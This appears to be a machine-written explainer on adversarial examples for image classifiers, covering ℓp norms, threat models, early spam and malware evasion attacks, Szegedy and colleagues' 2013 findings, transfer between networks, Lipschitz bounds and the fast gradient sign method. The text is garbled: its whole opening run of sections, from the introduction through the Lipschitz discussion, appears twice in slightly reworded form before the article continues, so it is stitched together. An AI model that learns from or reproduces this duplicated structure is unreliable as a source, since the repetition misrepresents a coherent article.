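# Why adversarial examples exist, and how the choice between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms changes the measurement of robustness

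## What are adversarial examples, and how were they discovered?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. For example, a neural network correctly labels a picture of a bus, but labels it an ostrich after a researcher adds a pattern too faint for a person to see. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, so the pattern matters as well as its size. Two groups of researchers described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed several competing explanations, and have found that a network's measured robustness depends on how they measure the size of a change.

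### Images, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is a vector x with d = 784 entries. A 32 by 32 colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Researchers usually scale every entry to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and sizes below are on that scale. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. Even changes this small can alter a classifier's answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed the answers of a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

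The network passes x through a series of layers and produces one score per class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to y. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

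Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each of the d pixel values, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Adding a small perturbation δ to the input changes the loss by roughly δ · ∇ₓL, the sum of each pixel value's change times its gradient entry. Attacks take little computation partly because the software that trains networks can also compute ∇ₓL with almost no extra work.

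### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To call δ small one needs a measure of size, and the field mostly uses the ℓp norms. The ℓp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. For p = 1 this is the total of all the changes, and for p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and the limit, the ℓ∞ norm, is simply the size of that entry. For an image of three pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12), the norms are:

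- ℓ1: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.19
- ℓ2: √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13
- ℓ∞: 0.12

Brightening all three pixels by 0.075 also gives an ℓ2 length of 0.13, but an ℓ∞ size of 0.075. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore permits the even brightening and forbids δ, while any ℓ2 limit either permits both or forbids both. Neither norm is a model of human vision, and Carlini and Wagner, who define all their attacks in such norms, say that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

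The threat model in most of this work consists of a norm and a budget ε, the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. People report three quantities that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks tried within ε. The smallest successful perturbation is the smallest change to a single image that an attack has found to alter the network's answer. A certified radius is a distance from a single image within which someone has proved that no perturbation alters the answer.

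Suppose an attack on an image succeeds with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.8, and a proof rules out success below 0.3. The distance to the nearest wrong answer is then between 0.3 and 0.8. At a budget of 0.5, the image counts towards measured robust accuracy because attacks have failed, but not towards certified accuracy because the proof does not cover that budget. True robust accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured with attacks.

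An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, or use the maximum allowed size, ε, to make the error as confident as possible. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two researchers who helped found it, consider the smallest perturbation useful for studying how sensitive a model is. For testing security, they recommend using the full ε and plotting accuracy as ε increases, since a classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered images may quickly become the less accurate one as the attack grows stronger.

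The most common defence, adversarial training, follows from the same definitions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for given weights. The outer minimum represents training, which chooses weights that keep even that worst loss low. Setting δ to zero gives ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a gradient attack on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed copies. The norm in the formula determines which perturbations are allowed, so a network that solves it for one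 norm is not guaranteed to be robust under another.

### Spam, malware and the first gradient attacks

Spam filter developers met the problem well before developers of image networks did. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up one number for each feature of an email and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. They assigned each possible edit a cost, in money or effort, and computed the lowest-cost set of edits that brings the total below the threshold. This is a search for the smallest successful perturbation, with size measured by cost instead of by changes to pixels. Soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers' practice of padding messages with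 words typical of legitimate mail.

Such filters are linear, meaning that they weight each feature separately and add the results. For a while it seemed that nonlinear classifiers might be safer. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov in which the most aggressive attack on a nonlinear malware detector worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think this explanation was mistaken, because the attack suited linear classifiers and had not been designed to evade a nonlinear one.

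In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues described an algorithm for altering a malicious input so that a classifier labels it legitimate. The classifier computes a number g(x) and labels the input malicious when g(x) is positive. Starting from a malicious input, the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step goes beyond a set distance from the starting point, the algorithm moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The researchers also tried adding a term that draws the search towards regions where legitimate examples are common, because g is more or less arbitrary far from any data and the search can get stuck there.

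They demonstrated the method on MNIST with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. They limited the change to an ℓ1 distance of about 19.6, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it a 7.

Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often certain keywords occur in it. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attack could only add keywords. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. Attacks succeeded almost as often without access to the detector's weights, when the team designed them using a substitute classifier trained on only 100 files labelled by the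 real detector. This is an early case of transfer, in which a perturbation made for one model also works against another.

Neural networks looked much more robust in the same experiment, but the team found that this was because the attack was poor. The network's output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Far more attacks succeeded once the extra term gave the search a direction to follow.

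### The ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the change could be invisible, which nothing in that earlier work had suggested. ICLR, the conference where the paper appeared, later named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award (ICLR, 2024). In *Christian Szegedy*, an undated Scale AI interview, the lead author recalled that he found the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see what a network attends to and was not studying security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it to a different class. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the altered images looked the same as the originals.

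For an image x and a wrong target label t, they set out to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where f(x) is the label that the network assigns. The condition on the pixel values, the "box", keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope for an optimiser to follow. They therefore minimised a sum, c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), in which the loss is now measured against the wrong label. A large c makes length expensive and the attack fails; a small c lets the perturbation grow until it succeeds. By repeating the minimisation for different values of c one can home in on a short perturbation that still works. The minimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the function. For a convex loss the procedure would find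 the true minimum. Network losses are not convex, so each length it returns is an upper bound on the real distance.

The team applied this method to small networks on MNIST, to AlexNet (which won the ImageNet competition in 2012), and to a network of about a billion weights trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average size of the change over 64 images was 0.006508, less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The target label for the AlexNet pictures in the paper was "ostrich".

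That figure is the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change over all d values. It equals the ℓ2 length of the change divided by √d. For MNIST, d is 784 and √d is 28, so multiplying the paper's numbers by 28 converts them into ℓ2 lengths. The table gives the average distance at which the attack reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

| Network (MNIST) | Error on unaltered test images | Root-mean-square size | ℓ2 length |
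|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Switching three pixels from black to white produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Spread over the whole image, a change of this length is about 16 brightness levels per pixel, which leaves the digit legible. The direction of the change matters greatly. A network still labelled 51% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise with a root-mean-square size of 1, about sixteen times larger than adversarial perturbations of this length.

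The classifiers in the first three rows have no hidden layers, yet they too have adversarial examples close by, so depth is not necessary for adversarial examples to exist. A heavy penalty on large weights more than doubled the distance to these examples, but it also nearly tripled the error on ordinary inputs. The two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units had a fraction of the linear classifiers' error, but were about as close to their adversarial examples as the lightly penalised linear classifier. The autoencoder was somewhat further away.

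### Perturbations that work on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each network on the adversarial examples made for the others. Enough of the error rates were well above those for noise to show that the examples transfer, but the rates varied widely. Perturbations of size 0.10 made for the linear classifier with the middle penalty caused 35.9% errors on the network with layers of 100 units and 27.3% on the one with layers of 200, while Gaussian noise of the same size caused none. Perturbations of size 0.058 made for the 100-unit network caused only 6.6% errors on the 200-unit one. The most heavily penalised linear classifier had error rates of 21% to 25%, but these are weak evidence of transfer because noise alone caused 18.3% errors on it.

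All those networks had trained on the same images, though, and might have learned the same quirks of that sample. To test this, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained networks A and B on one half and C on the other. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. The entries below are each network's error rates on images perturbed to fool A, B or C, with random noise for comparison.

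| Perturbation | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A (size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B (size 0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C (size 0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (size 0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
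| Gaussian noise (size 0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A raise C's error only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise. This is expected, because the search looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses A's boundary, and that perturbation need not cross C's. Stretching the perturbations in the same direction, from an ℓ2 length of 1.7 to 2.8, raises C's error to 43%, while noise of that length gives only 2.7%. (The paper's formula for the stretching, read literally, would produce an ℓ2 length of 0.1, but the text and results make sense only if 0.1 is the root-mean-square size.) So two networks with no training images in common share much of the direction in which they fail, and differ more in how large the perturbation must be.

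The team also mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. A network with two layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a weight penalty alone. The team wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits, and these error rates do not measure resistance to attack. Still, the procedure is recognisably an early, computationally intensive form of the min-max formula above.

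### What the Lipschitz bounds can prove

To explain adversarial examples, the team first looked at how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. A function's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is the smallest number K such that the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, K is the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. When layers follow one another, these factors can at worst multiply, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same product as the basic bound for networks whose activation functions do not increase distances.

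For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of all eight bounds is about 793,000.

A small bound would have been valuable because it would have ruled out small adversarial perturbations. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m in the scores. The score vector must move by at least m/√2 to close that gap, and an input change of length s moves it by at most K·s, so no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) can change the answer. This length is called a certified radius. With K = 793,000 and a generous margin of 10, it is 0.000009. Assuming an input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the perturbations that the team found for AlexNet had an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, nearly 300,000 times the certified radius.

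A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, however, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* itself points out. The product assumes the worst case at every layer, but the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, later showed that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and that the estimates then in use could be far too high. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a more basic objection in his reading-group *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), which is that the constant describes the worst stretching anywhere in the input space, while the puzzle is about what happens near ordinary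 photographs. The arithmetic above supports his objection.

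## What are adversarial examples, and how were they discovered?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network that correctly labels a picture of a bus can label it an ostrich after a researcher adds a pattern too faint for a person to see. Random speckle of the same strength rarely has this effect, so the pattern matters as well as its strength. Two groups of researchers described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed several competing explanations, and have found that how robust a network appears depends on how they measure the size of a change.

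### Images, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is a vector x with d = 784 entries. A 32 by 32 colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Researchers usually scale every entry from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and sizes below are on that scale. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used changes this small, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, to change the answers of a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

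The network passes x through a series of layers and produces one score per class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

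Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient, ∇ₓL, has d entries, one for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly δ · ∇ₓL, the sum over all pixel values of each change times its gradient entry. The software that trains networks can compute ∇ₓL with little extra work, which is one reason attacks require so little computation.

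### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To call δ small one needs a measure of size, and the field mostly uses the ℓp norms. The ℓp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. For p = 1 this is the total of all the changes, and for p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and the limit, the ℓ∞ norm, is simply the size of that entry. For an image of three pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12), the norms are:

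- ℓ1: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.19
- ℓ2: √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13
- ℓ∞: 0.12

Brightening all three pixels by 0.075 also gives an ℓ2 length of 0.13, but an ℓ∞ size of only 0.075. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the even brightening and forbids δ, while under an ℓ2 limit both changes are the same size. Neither norm models human vision. Carlini and Wagner define all their attacks in such norms, but they say that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

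In most of this work, the threat model consists of a norm and a budget ε, the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Researchers report three quantities that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks tried within ε. For a single image, the smallest successful perturbation is the smallest change an attack has found that alters the network's answer, and a certified radius is a distance within which provably no perturbation alters it.

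Suppose an attack on an image succeeds with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.8, and a proof shows that no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can succeed. The distance to the nearest misclassified input is then between 0.3 and 0.8. At a budget of 0.5, where attacks have failed but the proof does not apply, the image counts towards robust accuracy but not certified accuracy. The model's true robustness at a given budget is therefore at least its certified accuracy and at most the robust accuracy measured by attacks.

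An attacker can also choose between finding the shortest perturbation that works and using the whole budget to make the error as confident as possible. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its early researchers, Biggio and Roli (2017) consider the shortest perturbation useful for studying how sensitive a model is. For testing security, they want the attacker to use the full budget and accuracy to be plotted against a rising ε, since a classifier that is more accurate than others on unaltered images may quickly become less accurate than them as the attack grows stronger.

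The defence known as adversarial training follows from the same definitions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for given weights. The outer minimum represents training, which chooses weights that keep even that worst loss low. Setting δ to zero gives ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so the training program runs a gradient attack on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed copies. The formula depends on the norm, so a network that solves it for one norm is not guaranteed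 to be robust under another.

### Spam, malware and the first gradient attacks

Developers of spam filters met the problem well before developers of image networks did. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. Its filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up one number for each feature of an email and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The paper assigns a cost to every possible edit and computes the lowest-cost set of edits that brings the total below the threshold. This is a search for the smallest successful perturbation, measured in money or effort instead of changes to pixels. Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studied the common spammer's trick of padding a message with words typical of legitimate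 mail.

Such filters are linear, meaning that they weigh each feature separately and add up the results. For a while, nonlinear classifiers seemed like they might be safer. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov in which the most aggressive evasion of a nonlinear malware detector worked on 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov credited the nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli argue that the attack, which was good enough against linear classifiers, was too simple to work against nonlinear ones.

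Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), built an algorithm that could handle both. It attacks a classifier that computes a number g(x) and labels the input malicious when g(x) is positive. Starting from a malicious input, the algorithm takes small steps in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step goes beyond a set distance from the starting point, the algorithm moves back to the edge of the permitted region. They also tried adding a term that draws the search towards regions where legitimate examples are common, because g is more or less arbitrary far from any data and the search can get stuck there.

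They demonstrated the method on MNIST with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. They limited the change to an ℓ1 distance of about 19.6, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it a 7.

Their more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with counts of certain keywords as the features. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attack could only add keywords. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 keyword additions were nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The attack succeeded almost as often without the detector's weights, when the team designed it against a substitute classifier trained on only 100 files labeled by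 the real detector. This is an early example of transfer, in which a perturbation made for one model also works against another.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust in the same experiment because the attack was poor. The network's output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the extra term gave the search a direction to follow, many more attacks succeeded.

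### The ostriches

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that the change could be invisible, which nothing in the earlier work had suggested. ICLR, the conference where the paper appeared, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award in 2024. Szegedy, the lead author, recalled in an interview that he found the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see what a network had learned to pick out and was not studying security. They looked for the smallest change that turns one class into another, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change, but the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

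For an image x and a wrong target label t, they set out to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where f(x) is the label that the network assigns. The condition on the pixel values, the "box", keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope for an optimiser to follow. They therefore minimised a sum, c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), in which the loss now refers to the wrong label. A large c makes length expensive and the attack fails; a small c lets the perturbation grow until it succeeds. By repeating the minimisation for different values of c one can home in on a short perturbation that still works. The minimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the function. For a convex loss the procedure would find the true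 minimum. Network losses are not convex, so each length it returns is an upper bound on the real distance.

The team applied this to small networks on MNIST, to AlexNet (which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition), and to a network with about a billion weights, trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average size of the change over 64 images was 0.006508, less than two brightness levels out of 256. AlexNet labelled every altered image in the paper's display as an ostrich.

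That figure is the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change over all d values. It equals the ℓ2 length divided by √d. For MNIST, d is 784 and √784 = 28, so multiplying the paper's numbers by 28 converts them into ℓ2 lengths. The table gives the average distance at which the attack reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

| Network (MNIST) | Error on unaltered test images | Root-mean-square size | ℓ2 length |
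|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Switching three pixels from black to white produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.7. Spread over the whole image, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by about 16 brightness levels, which leaves the digit easy to read. Accuracy was still 51% under Gaussian noise with a root-mean-square size of 1, about 16 times larger than these perturbations, which shows how much the direction of a change matters.

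The linear classifiers in the first three rows have no hidden layers, yet they too have adversarial examples close by. A heavy penalty on large weights more than doubled the distance to these examples but nearly tripled the ordinary error. The two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units had a fraction of the linear classifiers' error, but their adversarial examples were about as close as those of the lightly penalised linear classifier. The autoencoder's were somewhat further away. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) complained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people still often read the results as a flaw of deep networks.

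### Perturbations that work on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each network on the adversarial examples made for the others. The results were uneven. Perturbations of size 0.10 made for the linear classifier with the middle penalty caused 35.9% errors on the network with layers of 100 units and 27.3% on the one with layers of 200, while Gaussian noise of the same size caused none. Perturbations of size 0.058 made for the 100-unit network caused only 6.6% errors on the 200-unit one. Error rates of 21% to 25% on the most heavily penalised linear classifier mean little, since noise alone caused 18.3%. Still, enough of the error rates are well above those from noise to show that the examples transfer.

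All those networks had learned from the same images, though, and might have learned the same quirks of that sample. To test this, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. The entries below give each network's error rate under perturbations made for A, B or C, and under random noise for comparison.

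| Perturbation | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A (size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B (size 0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C (size 0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (size 0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
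| Gaussian noise (size 0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A cause only 5.9% errors on C, against 2.4% for noise. This is expected because the search looks for the shortest perturbation and stops as soon as it crosses A's boundary, regardless of where C's boundary is. Stretching the perturbations from an ℓ2 length of 1.7 to 2.8, without changing their direction, raises C's error to 43%, while noise of that length causes only 2.7%. (Read literally, the paper's formula for the stretching would give an ℓ2 length of 0.1, but the text and results make sense only if 0.1 is the root-mean-square size.) So two networks with no training images in common are vulnerable in similar directions, and differ more in how large the perturbation must be.

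The team also tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data. A network with two layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a weight penalty alone. The team wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits, and the test error does not measure resistance to attack. Still, the procedure is recognisably an early, computationally intensive form of the min-max formula.

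### What the Lipschitz bounds can prove

To find an explanation, the team looked at how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. A function's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is the smallest number K such that the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, K is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. In the worst case, the stretching multiplies from layer to layer, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. The recent review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same product as the basic bound for networks whose activation functions do not stretch distances.

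For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product is about 793,000.

A small bound K would have been useful for proving robustness. An input change of ℓ2 length s moves the score vector by at most K·s. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, the score vector must move by at least m/√2 to close the gap, so no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K), the certified radius, can change the answer. With K = 793,000 and a margin of 10, this radius is about 0.000009. Assuming AlexNet's input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the perturbations that the team found for it had an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, nearly 300,000 times the certified radius.

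A large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* pointed out. The bound is a product that assumes the worst case at every layer, but the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) later showed that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and that the estimates then in use could be far too high. The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic objection in his reading-group *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), that the constant describes the worst stretching anywhere in the input space, while the puzzle is about what happens near ordinary photographs.

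### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues ended the paper with a guess about why the networks do well on test images even though every test image has an adversarial example very close to it. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy pockets so rare that a test set practically never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies near every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line but appear in every interval, however short.

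This cannot be literally true, because the network has a finite Lipschitz constant K. If the network labels x + δ an ostrich by some margin m, then by the argument about certified radii, it also labels every point within m/(√2·K) of x + δ an ostrich. Each such example therefore sits in a region with some volume, though possibly a tiny one. The looser claim that small adversarial regions are scattered everywhere could still be true. Someone in Shalizi's reading group observed that errors on a dense set of points need not affect the measured error rate at all. Shalizi agreed, but suggested that it would be hard to prove that adversarial images of dogs form a dense set.

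Transfer is harder to explain with pockets. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, those of A and those of C would lie in unrelated places, and a point in one of A's pockets would fool C about as often as noise does. Pockets also don't explain A's own column in the table well. The stretched perturbations end up 1.6 times as far from the original image as the point where the search stopped, far enough to have left a thin pocket, yet A still gets every one of them wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers when they moved steadily along the direction of their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. Szegedy and colleagues had themselves concluded from transfer that overfitting to one network or one training set could not be the full explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their picture of pockets.

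Tabacof and Valle set out to measure the regions in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), reasoning that isolated points or thin pockets would be much less worrying than large, compact regions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) returns to the idea of small cells in another form. It describes single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 different images, change each image's classification to a label chosen in advance. From this, it estimates that there are roughly 10^100 distinct class regions around every image. The estimate describes how finely one network divides the space, but it doesn't explain why another network, trained on different digits, makes errors in so many of the same directions.

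## Are networks fooled because they behave almost linearly?

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are too linear, so thousands of tiny changes to the input, each pushing the score the same way, add up to a large change in the output. This is almost the opposite of the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. It would also explain transfer, since two networks that learn similar weights from different images of digits would fail in similar directions.

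### Small changes that add up

Take a classifier that computes a single score w·x, with one weight per pixel value, and answers according to the sign of the score. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the shift is largest when each entry is ε with the sign of its weight, δ = ε·sign(w), and it then equals

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072. With weights of size 0.01 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the score shifts by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs of δ are random instead, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the first moves the score about 55 times as far. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, the first would lower a probability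 of 0.70 to 0.47, while the second would typically change it by less than half a percentage point.

Deep networks are not linear, but many consist of linear pieces. The common ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers chose such units because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear near the image and applied the same reasoning with its gradient in place of w:

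δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas the L-BFGS attack of 2013 needed a long search. For logistic regression it finds the exact worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget, and for deep networks it finds an approximation.

| Classifier | Data | ℓ∞ budget | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% without attack) | not given |
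| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
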